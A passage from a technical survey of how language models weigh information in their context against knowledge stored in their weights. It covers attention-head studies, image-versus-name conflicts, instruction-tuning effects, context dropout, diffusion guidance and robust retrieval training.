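| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads had suppressed the context's answer when the prompt used the sentence, but two of them had promoted it when the prompt used the passage. The same head can therefore act as a memory head for one prompt and a context head for another.

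Switching off several heads at once is risky because changing an early head alters the state that later heads receive, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it alone. With false passages, the original model gave the correct remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the most useful single component raised this to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

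To address this, they first choose heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, with every kind of context. They then run the model twice, saving these heads' outputs during the first run and adding scaled copies of them during the second. This strengthens or weakens each head by an amount that the other adjustments can't alter. The table shows Gemma's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions.

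| Method | No false context | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Adjusting the chosen heads in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Adjusting them in two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Switching heads off with Jin and colleagues' method lowered Gemma's score by 17 points even without any false context, so the heads had other uses, at least in this model. In Llama 2 7B the score fell by only 2 points. Their method did about as well there as the newer one on false sentences (82.0% against 82.5%), but much worse on false passages (54.5% against 83.0%).

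The two-run method can also increase reliance on context. On five datasets where the context's answer counted as correct, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%. But someone has to decide in advance whether the model should follow the context or its memory, so the method doesn't make the model better at choosing between them.

Li and colleagues call their finding a "superposition" of context and memory in the same heads. Strictly, the reversals show that a head's effect depends on the prompt, not that it carries both signals at once. For that, the researchers offer a theory. They analyse a tiny transformer that learns two tasks: recalling the answer that belongs to a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. One attention head can learn both. If a prompt then calls for both tasks, the remembered answer wins when

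exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

Here C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the head gives to the word to be copied and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly each promotes its answer. The proof that ordinary training produces such a head assumes an even simpler network, so it shows how the superposition could arise but doesn't establish that it arose this way in Gemma.

In another causal test, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026, *To Copy or Not to Copy*) directly changed the internal states of three small models. They averaged each model's states on false contexts that were relevant to the subject, and separately on irrelevant contexts that mentioned the same false answer, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages. Making a model copy from the context took 3 times this difference, while making it recall from memory took 30 times. Copying could also be induced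 at more places in the prompt. Recall returned only when they changed the state at the false answer itself, and the text became less fluent.

Restoring recall succeeded more often than inducing copying, although the researchers conclude that copying is easier to induce. On PopQA, the best setting restored the remembered answer in 66% of cases in Gemma 2 2B but induced copying in only 34%. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have made recall harder to restore.

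### Names and pictures

Models that accept images can face the same conflict when the subject is shown in a picture. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) gave models false text about a celebrity, building or artwork, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The researchers kept only subjects that a model could recognise in the picture and whose true facts it could recall in both question formats.

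The table shows how often seven models gave the remembered answer when asked who made an artwork.

| Model | Artwork named | Artwork shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 37.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 24.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 14.5% | 24.5% |

For the locations of buildings, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 2.2% with names to 83.0% with pictures. For celebrities' occupations, pictures raised the rate in every model, from 2 points in Gemma 3 27B to 35 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For their birth years, the rates with names and with pictures never differed by more than about 3 points. The context was always false, so the remembered answers were correct. If the context contained a genuine update, answering from memory would give an outdated answer.

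The proposed explanation is timing. When the question contains a name, early attention can link it to the same name in the context, and the feed-forward layers then add less of the remembered fact. The model needs more layers to recognise a picture of, say, the Eiffel Tower, and by then it is too late to suppress the remembered fact.

Paraselli and colleagues tested this on the smallest model of each family, using the facts with the largest gaps:

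- **Switching off feed-forward layers** at the positions of the name or picture moved the models towards the context's answer, much more for pictures than for names.
- **Blocking attention** from the name to the context moved them strongly towards memory. Restoring the feed-forward outputs from the normal run removed most of this shift, so attention had worked mainly by changing what those layers added. Blocking attention from a picture had little effect.
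- **Copying late states of the picture into the first layer** gave the network an already recognised subject to start with. The share of remembered answers then fell close to the level for names.

The last test is the best evidence that timing matters. Switching off the feed-forward layers might simply have stopped the model from recognising the picture, leaving it only the context to answer from. The late states copied in the last test came from a run without the false text, so they did not already contain its claim. In Ministral, though, copying the latest states also produced more answers that matched neither source.

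The results for Gemma 3 27B, which had almost no gap, also support the account. Blocking attention to the context moved it towards memory for both names and pictures, so it seems to suppress remembered facts in both cases.

When the researchers replaced the name in the false text with a picture, models answered from memory more often if the question used a name and less often if it showed the same picture. The drop was smaller when the question showed a different picture of the same subject. Asking the models to reason step by step helped less, narrowing the gap from 27 to 16 points in Gemma 3 12B but not in the other two models.

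### Why repeating a claim can stop working

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an idealised transformer, repeating a false claim does not always override the remembered answer, however many times it is repeated. As the number of identical copies of the claim after a question grows, the internal state approaches a fixed limit. The answer changes for good only if the claimed answer scores higher than the original one in that limit.

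The effect levels off because the shares of attention always add up to 1. As a simplified example, suppose the remembered answer leads by 3 points, and the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as ten copies of the claim. With N copies, the claim's share of attention is N / (N + 10), which is 9% for one copy, 50% for ten and 99% for a thousand. If the claim would add 2 points to its answer when it received all the attention, no number of copies can close the gap. If it would add 5, the answer changes at the sixteenth copy.

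The proof assumes that the prompt can grow without limit and that internal states stay within fixed bounds. Under these assumptions, attention to the question also shrinks towards zero, so the limit may be a poor guide to shorter prompts. In six real models with up to 7 billion weights, most layers had nearly settled by 1,000 copies. Hu and colleagues used their estimate of the limit to predict whether answers would change, and were right in about 80% to 86% of cases on average.

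The test supports the theory mainly for answers that change with repetition. For five of the six models, the reported accuracy and F1 score (which leaves out correctly predicted non-changes) are consistent only if almost no answers were correctly predicted to stay the same.

Fouilhé and colleagues observed the levelling off directly. A second copy of the false sentence raised every Pythia model's rate of false answers to between 85% and 97%, and four or eight copies raised it little further.

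### Context as a correction to an error

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Gap Correction Helps*, describe the effect of context geometrically. They treat the model's output and the correct answer as points in a space. The error e is the arrow from the correct answer to the output, and adding context moves the output by a correction g, so the new error is e + g. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between g and the direction straight back to the correct answer. It is 1 if the correction points exactly the right way, 0 if it points sideways and −1 if it points the wrong way. Then

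|e + g|² = |e|² − 2ρ|e||g| + |g|²

The new error is smaller than the old one exactly when ρ > |g| / (2|e|). The correction must therefore point at least partly in the right direction and not be too large. In two dimensions, suppose the output is 4 units to the right of the correct answer, so e = (4, 0).

| Correction g | ρ | Size ratio, g to 2e | New error | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 1 | 0.38 | (1, 0) | 1 |
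| (−9, 0) | 1 | 1.13 | (−5, 0) | 5 |
| (−3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.53 | (1, 3) | 3.2 |
| (−6, 6) | 0.71 | 1.06 | (−2, 6) | 6.3 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 0.38 | (7, 0) | 7 |

The correction (−9, 0) points directly at the correct answer but overshoots it by enough that the error grows from 4 to 5. Doubling the helpful correction (−3, 3) also makes it harmful. If the model was already exactly right, e is zero and any correction makes the output worse.

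Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, the size of the correction is at most a constant times the product of two quantities, the attention to the context and the difference between the internal representations of the context and the question. In four real models with about 8 billion weights each, the size of the correction rose with this product (a correlation of 0.77).

They also report that almost every case where the error shrank met the condition on ρ. This isn't independent evidence, because the condition follows from vector arithmetic. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the correction grew, which is more informative because it suggests that overshooting can make correct answers wrong. Still, corrections in the wrong direction were a more common cause of harm. The data included only questions that the models had answered incorrectly without context, so they don't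 show how often context turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The theory was somewhat useful for selecting contexts. The researchers trained a small model to predict ρ, discarded contexts that were likely to fail the condition, and chose the remaining context with the largest expected correction. With one worked example selected this way in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 47.6% for the best existing selection method and 46.0% without an example.

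## Does ordinary training teach models to rely on context?

A model learns both to recall facts and to copy them from a passage during pretraining, by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. That text has no labels showing when to trust a document over memory, so how much the model relies on each must come from patterns in the text itself.

### What the pretraining text has to contain

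Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, wrote the training text themselves to find out which regularities matter. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study, and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on their biographies. During training, they tested whether the model could recall a fact without context, whether it could read a fact about a new person from a passage, and which answer it gave when a passage contradicted a fact from training.

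| Training text | Recalls facts | Reads new facts from a passage | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once per document | Yes | No | Memory |
| Each fact twice per document | Yes | Yes | Context |
| Twice, with 1% of first mentions wrong | Yes | Falls to 31.5% | Memory |
| The same, with some people far more common than others | Best for common people | 84.0% | Memory for common people, context for rare ones |

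Repetition within a document matters because it gives the model something to copy. The model can predict the first mention of a fact only from memory, but when the document restates the fact in different words, the model can look back at that mention. The model learned to use the context earlier in training than it learned to recall facts, probably because one copying skill works for every person described, while the model has to memorise each person's facts separately.

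The model trained on clean repeated text followed the passage when it contradicted facts from training, even though the model gave those facts an average probability of 0.998 without a passage. Kim and colleagues call this over-reliance because real language models tend to keep their high-confidence answers. But the first mention of a fact was never wrong in this model's training data, so following it was the right policy there.

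Errors in the first mentions led the model to prefer its memory instead. When 1% of first mentions are wrong, copying is right 99% of the time, so by the break-even rule from the bridge example, a model should keep its own answer once it is more than 99% sure. The model's average confidence in the trained facts was 99.7%, which is above that threshold.

But once memory could predict nearly everything in the training text, the model rarely needed to copy from the context, and it became worse at reading passages about people it had never seen. Mentioning some people much more often than others largely prevented this. Each person's frequency was proportional to 1 / rank, so the most common person accounted for about 9% of all mentions and the rarest appeared 1/50,000 as often. The model never learned the rare people well, so copying remained useful throughout training. Uneven frequency without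 any errors was not enough, because the model then mostly followed the context however confident it was.

The balance was sensitive to the training data. With 5% of first mentions wrong, reading accuracy ended at 63.9% even with uneven frequencies, and with 10% wrong, at 57.4%. In a separate test with 100,000 equally common people, the small network never learned to recall facts reliably.

Kim and colleagues warn that developers may harm this balance if they remove too much repetition from training data or reduce the differences in how often facts occur. But the repetition that matters is within a document, so removing duplicate documents, a common cleaning step, would leave it in place.

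They also looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout pretraining. The tests used the capitals of real countries, the capitals of 100 invented countries, and real countries with a wrong capital in the prompt. Again, the models learned to read answers from the context before they learned to recall them from memory. When the two conflicted, the models followed the context early in training and their memory later. Larger models ended with a stronger preference for memory. Olmo 7B, another open model, developed similarly.

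This shows that the sequence occurs in real pretraining, but not that the same three properties cause it, because nobody varied those properties in the real text. Capitals are also among the most frequently repeated facts, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Why reliance rises and then falls

After pretraining, models usually go through instruction tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that reliance on context increases at first during this tuning, then decreases. The decrease is unexpected because many of the training examples include a document or table that the answer should draw on.

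Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on public instruction datasets. Every 50 training steps, they tested the models on three sets of prompts that conflict with what the models had already learned. The first set contains biographies that credit famous works to the wrong people, such as one in which Enrico Fermi paints the *Mona Lisa*. The second contains fluent accounts of false world events. The third asks for an unusual ending to a well-known saying, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

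When Llama 2 was tuned on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the false world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. For the sayings, the share rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Average scores on four standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension, kept improving long after the decline began. The researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion.

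A model that stops answering that Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa* when the context says so may have become better at rejecting false claims. But a user who asks for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy" has made no factual claim to doubt, so a model that still answers "fonder" is relying too little on the context.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on two kinds of training example. In one, the user gives the model a table of scores and asks it to rank the players, which it can't do without the table. In the other, the user gives it an account of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for. The model can answer this without the account, so the context is redundant, just as an instruction is redundant when a robot's camera image already shows what the task is.

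Training raises the score of the correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The figures below are invented to show how the balance can shift.

| Training example | p, early | Push, early | p, later | Push, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking from a table of scores | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Messi's country | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

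Early in training, the ranking example affects the model more, and the model improves on it by paying attention to the context. Later the model handles such examples well, so the Messi example has more effect. If the model's memory predicts that answer more strongly than the article does, the model can improve further by shifting attention from the article to the name "Messi". It then does the same on questions where the context and its memory disagree.

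The researchers proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three parts, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", where Bangkok is the context and Thailand the subject. Leaving out a small term for the word "capital", the scores of the possible answers are

scores = attention to context × scores from context + attention to subject × scores from subject

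The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model starts with equal attention to the context and the subject.
- In the essential examples, the subject alone favours no answer. In the redundant ones, it gives the correct answer more than twice the probability that the context alone does.
- There are at least as many essential examples as redundant ones.
- Training adjusts only the attention, not the stored facts.
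- All contexts share a common component in their internal representation, and all subjects share another. Attention learned on one example can therefore carry over to others.

Under these conditions, the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back. The result covers only two steps and holds for a suitably chosen learning rate (the size of each step), so it shows that the reversal can happen but not that it explains a decline over hundreds of steps. Two further results suggest why the decline might continue. Examples of pure recall, which have no context, also push attention towards the subject. If training can also change the stored facts, the model starts to memorise the answers to the essential examples, which makes their context redundant too.

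Experiments on Llama 2 are better evidence about real models. They used two public instruction datasets, TULU and Alpaca, and a reading-comprehension dataset, SQuAD. Each experiment tested a different explanation for the decline.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests | Did reliance still fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 5% of Alpaca examples that name countries or capitals, then test on capitals | Tuning taught the model the tested facts | Yes |
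| Keep only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples with a context | Too many examples had no context | Yes |
| Tune on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer | The contexts were not useful enough | Yes |
| Tell the model to answer only from the context | The request was unclear | Yes |
| Adjust all the weights, not a small added set | The tuning method caused it | Yes |
| Remove the quarter of examples that are easiest to answer without their context | Redundant contexts caused it | Barely on Alpaca, not at all on SQuAD |

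Only the last change largely prevented the decline, as the explanation predicts. The smaller dataset can't explain this, because keeping only 30% of Alpaca removed far more data and did not help.

If redundant context is the cause, adding examples whose context contradicts memory should counteract its effect. The researchers added passages with swapped names, like those of Longpre and colleagues, in an amount equal to 10% of Alpaca. The model then followed the false biographies more often, but its results on the sayings did not improve, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. When the added passages made up only 1% of TULU, they had little effect on either problem.

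Goyal and colleagues suggest that performance on SQuAD fell because its passages agree with the facts, whereas the added examples discourage factual answers. This implies that the model had not simply learned to follow the passage, since a model that did so would answer SQuAD questions correctly whether or not the passage was true.

### Tuning with context and without it

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared two models tuned on the same 29,000 examples. During tuning, one model received a relevant passage before each part of the answer that the passage supported, while the other received only the instruction and the answer. Both models received passages at test time. In the conflict test, the passage supports a false answer, and a model is scored as correct if it gives that answer.

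| Base model | Conflict test, tuned without context | Tuned with context | Average of 11 tests, tuned without context | Tuned with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 66.5% |

The models tuned with context followed it more, but including passages in the training data was not enough by itself to cause this. When the researchers also trained Llama 3.1 to predict the words of the passages, its conflict score was 47.0%, lower than with no passages. The researchers suggest that the model then stores the passages in its weights instead of learning to look things up in them.

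Tuning with context made the models worse at answering without it. To see why, the researchers tuned more models on false facts. Models tuned with context learned fewer of the false facts and kept more of their original knowledge than those tuned without it, apparently because they could predict the answers from the passages without changing what they remembered.

A half-and-half mixture gave the most balanced single model, which averaged 55.6 over tests with and without context. Keeping two models, and using the context-tuned one whenever a question came with a passage, scored 56.7. This rule would work badly with unreliable passages, because the context-tuned model relies on passages most. Lee and colleagues assume throughout that the context is reliable. Even so, the context-tuned model's advantage shrank as the number of retrieved passages grew to 20, perhaps because that model was more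 easily distracted.

The habit also partly carried over to images. The researchers turned each language model into a vision-language model with the same further training. With Llama 3.1, the context-tuned version scored 56.8 for the accuracy and completeness of its image descriptions, and the other scored 54.5.

These results seem to conflict with context-parametric inversion, where even tuning on passages eventually reduced reliance on context. Lee and colleagues say the earlier work used training data without external knowledge, but that isn't true of its SQuAD experiment or the one that used only Alpaca examples with a context. A simpler explanation for the apparent conflict is that Lee and colleagues compared finished models and did not track reliance during tuning. A model tuned with context can end up relying on it more than one tuned without context, even if its reliance peaked partway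 through tuning and then fell.

### The effect of chat markers

Chat programs wrap each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that these markers can make a fine-tuned model worse at using the user's text. The paper's main test hides one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. Nothing in the text contradicts the sentence, so a failure means the model missed useful context.

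Of the eight open models tested, one retrieved 99.3% of the key words without the markers and 84.7% with them. The other seven lost between 0.2 and 4.9 percentage points when the markers were added. The weights were the same in both conditions, so tuning had not destroyed the ability to find the sentence.

The markers also reduced the models' attention to the user's text. When the researchers increased that attention again in Llama 2 13B, retrieval rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, which recovered less than half of the loss from the 95.8% it reached without markers. Lower attention therefore explains at most part of the loss.

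Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the tuning data. They scored each training example by how much a tuned model attended to the user's text while producing the answer. By this measure, only 10% to 23% of the examples in three public datasets depended strongly on that text.

To remedy this, they added a special symbol to those instructions during tuning and to every question at test time. In nine combinations of model and dataset, this raised reading-comprehension scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama 2 7B had the largest gain in sentence retrieval, from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its rating for general chat fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The symbol may also have led the model to learn the style of the few examples that carried it.

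### Opposite results before and after tuning

Two studies compared how often pretrained models followed false context before and after instruction tuning, and found opposite results. Kim and colleagues tested two models tuned on TULU. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested three smaller models and the tuned versions released by their developers. They presented each false fact either as one sentence or as a passage with invented evidence.

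| Model | False context | Followed it before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Wrong capital | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo 7B | Wrong capital | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | One sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | One sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | One sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Passage | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Passage | 100.0% | 87.8% |
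| Gemma 3 4B | Passage | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues asked questions, while Pandere and colleagues, in the one-sentence test, gave the models text to continue, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Repeating "basketball" is a natural continuation for a pretrained model, whether or not it treats the first sentence as true. The high rates before tuning could therefore partly reflect repetition, which tuning then reduced.

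The missing chat markers are a less likely explanation for the drop in context use. Pandere and colleagues left them out so that both versions of each model received identical input. In Wang and colleagues' test, removing the markers made tuned models use the context more.

The stage of tuning could also matter. If reliance on context rises and then falls during tuning, comparing the model before and after can show either an increase or a decrease, depending on when tuning stops. Goyal and colleagues found this rise and fall in Pythia 6.9B tuned on TULU, and Kim and colleagues report a large overall increase for the same model and dataset. Both results can be true if reliance ended below its peak but well above its starting point. The developers' own tuned models were trained differently, so their reliance may have ended lower. Testing copies of one model saved throughout tuning, with both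 kinds of prompt, would distinguish between these explanations.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments with artificial biographies, later training could also move reliance in either direction. A model pretrained on text in which 1% of first mentions were wrong relied more on context after a short period of training on clean text. A model pretrained on clean text relied more on memory after training on text with errors, especially where it was confident. The direction therefore depends on how reliable context is in the tuning data, so knowing that a model was instruction-tuned isn't enough to predict it.

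Tuning seems to preserve most of the attention heads that strongly influence whether a model gives the context's answer or the one it remembers. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by this influence, and eight or nine of the top ten were the same before and after tuning. In the pretrained Gemma, switching off five heads that favor the context's answer lowered the share of answers that followed the context by 83 percentage points, while switching off random heads had almost no effect.

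The researchers conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads instead of building a new mechanism. The overlap is better evidence that tuning builds no new mechanism than that it adjusts the heads' strength. On average, the heads' measured leaning towards context or memory hardly changed, although the models' behaviour changed by 40 to 50 points. One test would be to restore the heads' original strength in a tuned model and see whether the old behaviour returns.

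The tuned models' resistance to single false sentences is reasonable, because a bare claim is weak evidence against a well-known fact. But the models still followed false passages 88% to 99% of the time. These passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question so, as with Xie and colleagues' passages, coherence may not be the only reason they worked. The fluent false accounts that Goyal and colleagues used, however, lost some of their influence during tuning.

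## What does training with missing or corrupted context achieve?

In ordinary training, how much a model learns to rely on context is a side effect of the training text. Developers can also set this reliance deliberately with context-perturbation training, which removes, damages or replaces some of the context in the training examples. The simplest methods change only the context and keep the correct answer as the target. For the bridge question, the model may receive the right page, no page or a page with the date 1936, but the target answer is always 1931.

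If c′ is the perturbed context, training minimises the average over all examples of

−log p(y | x, c′)

This loss is 0.22 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. To see what the best possible model does, take all the training examples that present the same evidence, and suppose that the context's answer is correct in a share f of them. With two possible answers, a model that gives the context's answer probability p has an average loss of

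−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is zero when p = f, so the best prediction is the actual frequency. Now suppose that a share q of the training contexts is wrong, and that nothing distinguishes them from the right ones. By Bayes' rule,

f / (1 − f) = (prior odds of the context's answer) × (1 − q) / q

This is the odds rule from the bridge calculation, applied to a source that is correct 1 − q of the time. Corrupting 10% of the pages would teach the model to give 1936 a probability of 0.69. With no corruption, the best policy is to copy from the page every time, however strong the model's memory is. Kim and colleagues' model did this after training on clean repeated text.

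### Why the corruption has to resemble real errors

The share q applies only to contexts that look alike to the model. If the model can recognize corrupted contexts, it can learn one rule for them and another for the rest. For example, if 20% of the training contexts are random words and the other 80% are correct pages, the best predictor ignores the random words and relies completely on every fluent page, because no fluent page in training was wrong. It would pass any test that uses random words as the corrupted context, but it would still copy every error from a well-written website.

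The amount of corruption matters too. A model trained on contexts that were wrong half the time will rely on them too little if they are usually right in use. This may have happened in Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning on image descriptions.

Real errors are difficult to imitate in training. *Bi-directional Context-Enhanced Speech Large Language Models for Multilingual Conversational ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser that uses transcripts of the neighbouring sentences as context. To prepare the model for the flawed transcripts it will receive in use, each training transcript has a 50% chance of losing up to a quarter of its characters, in one to three gaps. But speech recognisers often write a plausible wrong word instead, and then there is no gap to show that the transcript is wrong.

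### Removing the context at random

Context dropout is the simplest perturbation:

c′ = nothing, with probability p_drop; otherwise c′ = c

Dropping the context from some training examples teaches one network to estimate both p(y | x) and p(y | x, c). Missing context is then no longer outside the network's training data, as it may have been for Lakomkin and colleagues' speech recogniser. In theory, dropout doesn't help with wrong contexts, because every context left in the training data is correct. In practice, it could help indirectly, since the examples without context train the network to extract more information from the task input.

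In image generation, the same dropout lets users adjust how strongly the context affects the output. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until an image remains. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε in the current image z. The context c is the kind of thing to draw, such as a malamute. After training with dropout, the network can make this estimate with or without the label, and the sampler combines the two:

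guided estimate = (1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z)

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it. With w = 0 the sampler uses 0.5, the ordinary result. With w = 1 it uses 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, and with w = 3 it uses 1.1, so positive values of w exaggerate the label's effect. Setting w to −1 would give 0.3 and remove the label's influence. Some papers shift this scale by one. In *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026), 0 means no conditioning, 1 means ordinary conditioning, and larger values mean guidance.

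Ho and Salimans measured the effect with two scores. The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when an image classifier easily recognises what the images show. These are their results for small images with 10% dropout.

| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

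Strong guidance makes each image a clearer example of its class, but the images become less varied, which raises the FID. A little dropout is enough. At an Inception score of about 131, the FID was 7.2 with 10% dropout, 7.7 with 20% and 9.1 with 50%. Generating an image also takes more computation with this method, because each step requires two estimates instead of one.

Guidance strengthens the influence of wrong labels as much as that of right ones, so it adjusts how much the model relies on context without making that reliance more selective. This is rarely a problem in image generation, where the label is the user's request.

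Dropout is no longer the only way to get this control. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) reports equally good guidance from models trained without it. Developers still use dropout, though. For *UniVL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator that reads its instructions from words written on the picture, and they randomly dropped either the whole picture or one of its two encodings.

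### Speech recognition with imperfect history

A speech recogniser can use what the speaker has just said as context. In training, this history usually consists of correct transcripts, but in use it consists of the recogniser's own transcripts, including their errors. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, their March 2026 study, Guo and colleagues call this mismatch contextual exposure bias. They trained a model on TED talks and tried three remedies:

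- **Realistic errors:** the training history came from Whisper, another speech recogniser, instead of from correct transcripts.
- **Context dropout:** half of the training examples had no history.
- **Preference training:** the researchers collected training examples on which the model's word error rate exceeded 20%, and trained it to prefer the correct transcript to its own faulty one.

For the preference training, let Δ be the log-probability of the correct transcript minus that of the faulty one, and let Δ₀ be the same difference before this stage. The loss is

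−log σ(0.1 × (Δ − Δ₀))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the correct transcript grows.

The table shows word error rates when the model used its own transcripts as history. Without any history, the error rate was 7.89%.

| Previous utterances | Training history | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 5.85% | 7.47% |
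| 1 | Whisper's | 5.62% | 7.21% |
| 1 | Whisper's, then preference training | 5.69% | 5.32% |
| 2 | Correct | 6.89% | 5.59% |
| 2 | Whisper's | 8.15% | 5.47% |
| 2 | Whisper's, then preference training | 5.07% | 5.17% |

With two previous utterances transcribed by Whisper as context, dropout lowered the error rate from 8.15% to 5.47%, and preference training lowered it to 5.17%. Training on realistic transcription errors contributed little to this improvement, since a model trained on correct history with the same dropout reached 5.59%. Without dropout, training on those errors made the model worse.

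With one previous utterance, dropout raised the error rate from 5.62% to 7.21%. The results are erratic in general. Without dropout or preference training, the model trained on Whisper's history had error rates of 87.37% with four previous utterances and 135.57% with five. These fell to 8.80% and 10.74% when the researchers replaced the model's own history with irrelevant text, so the very high error rates depended on the model reading its own output. Perhaps one runaway transcript became the history for the next utterance and caused another. The study gives a single result for each setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller swings.

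Preference training lowered the error rate in nine of ten settings, while further ordinary training on the same difficult examples often raised it, in one case from 5.47% to 6.10%. With two previous utterances as context, preference training reached an error rate of 5.07% without dropout, slightly lower than with it.

Dropout was more useful when the history was irrelevant.

| Training (two previous utterances, Whisper's history) | Own history | Irrelevant history |
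|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 5.47% | 7.93% |
| Preference training only | 5.07% | 6.59% |
| Both | 5.17% | 5.63% |

Using both methods raised the error rate by 0.1 points with the model's own history and lowered it by almost a full point with irrelevant history. But the 5.63% error rate with irrelevant history is far below the 7.89% of the model without history, and irrelevant text can't have supplied the missing words. Much of the overall improvement must therefore come from something other than the content of the history, such as the additional training.

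The gains were smaller on audiobooks, which the model had not trained on. With two previous utterances, the average error rate was 7.32% after training with dropout and 7.02% after preference training, compared with 7.31% without history. The researchers applied the weights added by preference training at only a quarter of their trained strength. At five-eighths, the error rate on the talks rose to 53%. They compared these strengths on the same recordings they used for their main results, so the final figures may look slightly better than they should.

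### Mixing good and bad passages

Developers can train question-answering models on passages that a search engine might return. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 questions from each of three question sets. They paired each question, or each step of a multi-step question, with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. They also trained one control model without passages and another with only top results.

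The scores below are averages over the three sets.

| Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Random passage | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

Training on the mixture instead of top results raised scores by 3.2 points when the model was tested with random passages, and hardly changed them otherwise. After training on the mixture, random passages did almost no harm compared with a model trained and tested without passages, which averaged 48.7. The benefit was largest for the kind of bad context missing from training on top results, as expected from the objective. None of the training passages was deliberately false, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to misinformation.

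Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't require retraining the language model. The model generates one answer with the passage and one without it. A small second model then checks whether the passage supports the first answer. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer generated without the passage. The table shows how the filter affected Llama 2 13B, without retraining, on two of the question sets.

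| Passage | Search questions, no filter | With filter | Multi-step questions, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | | 32.0 | |
| Top result | 41.0 | 38.4 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| Random | 28.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 32.0 |

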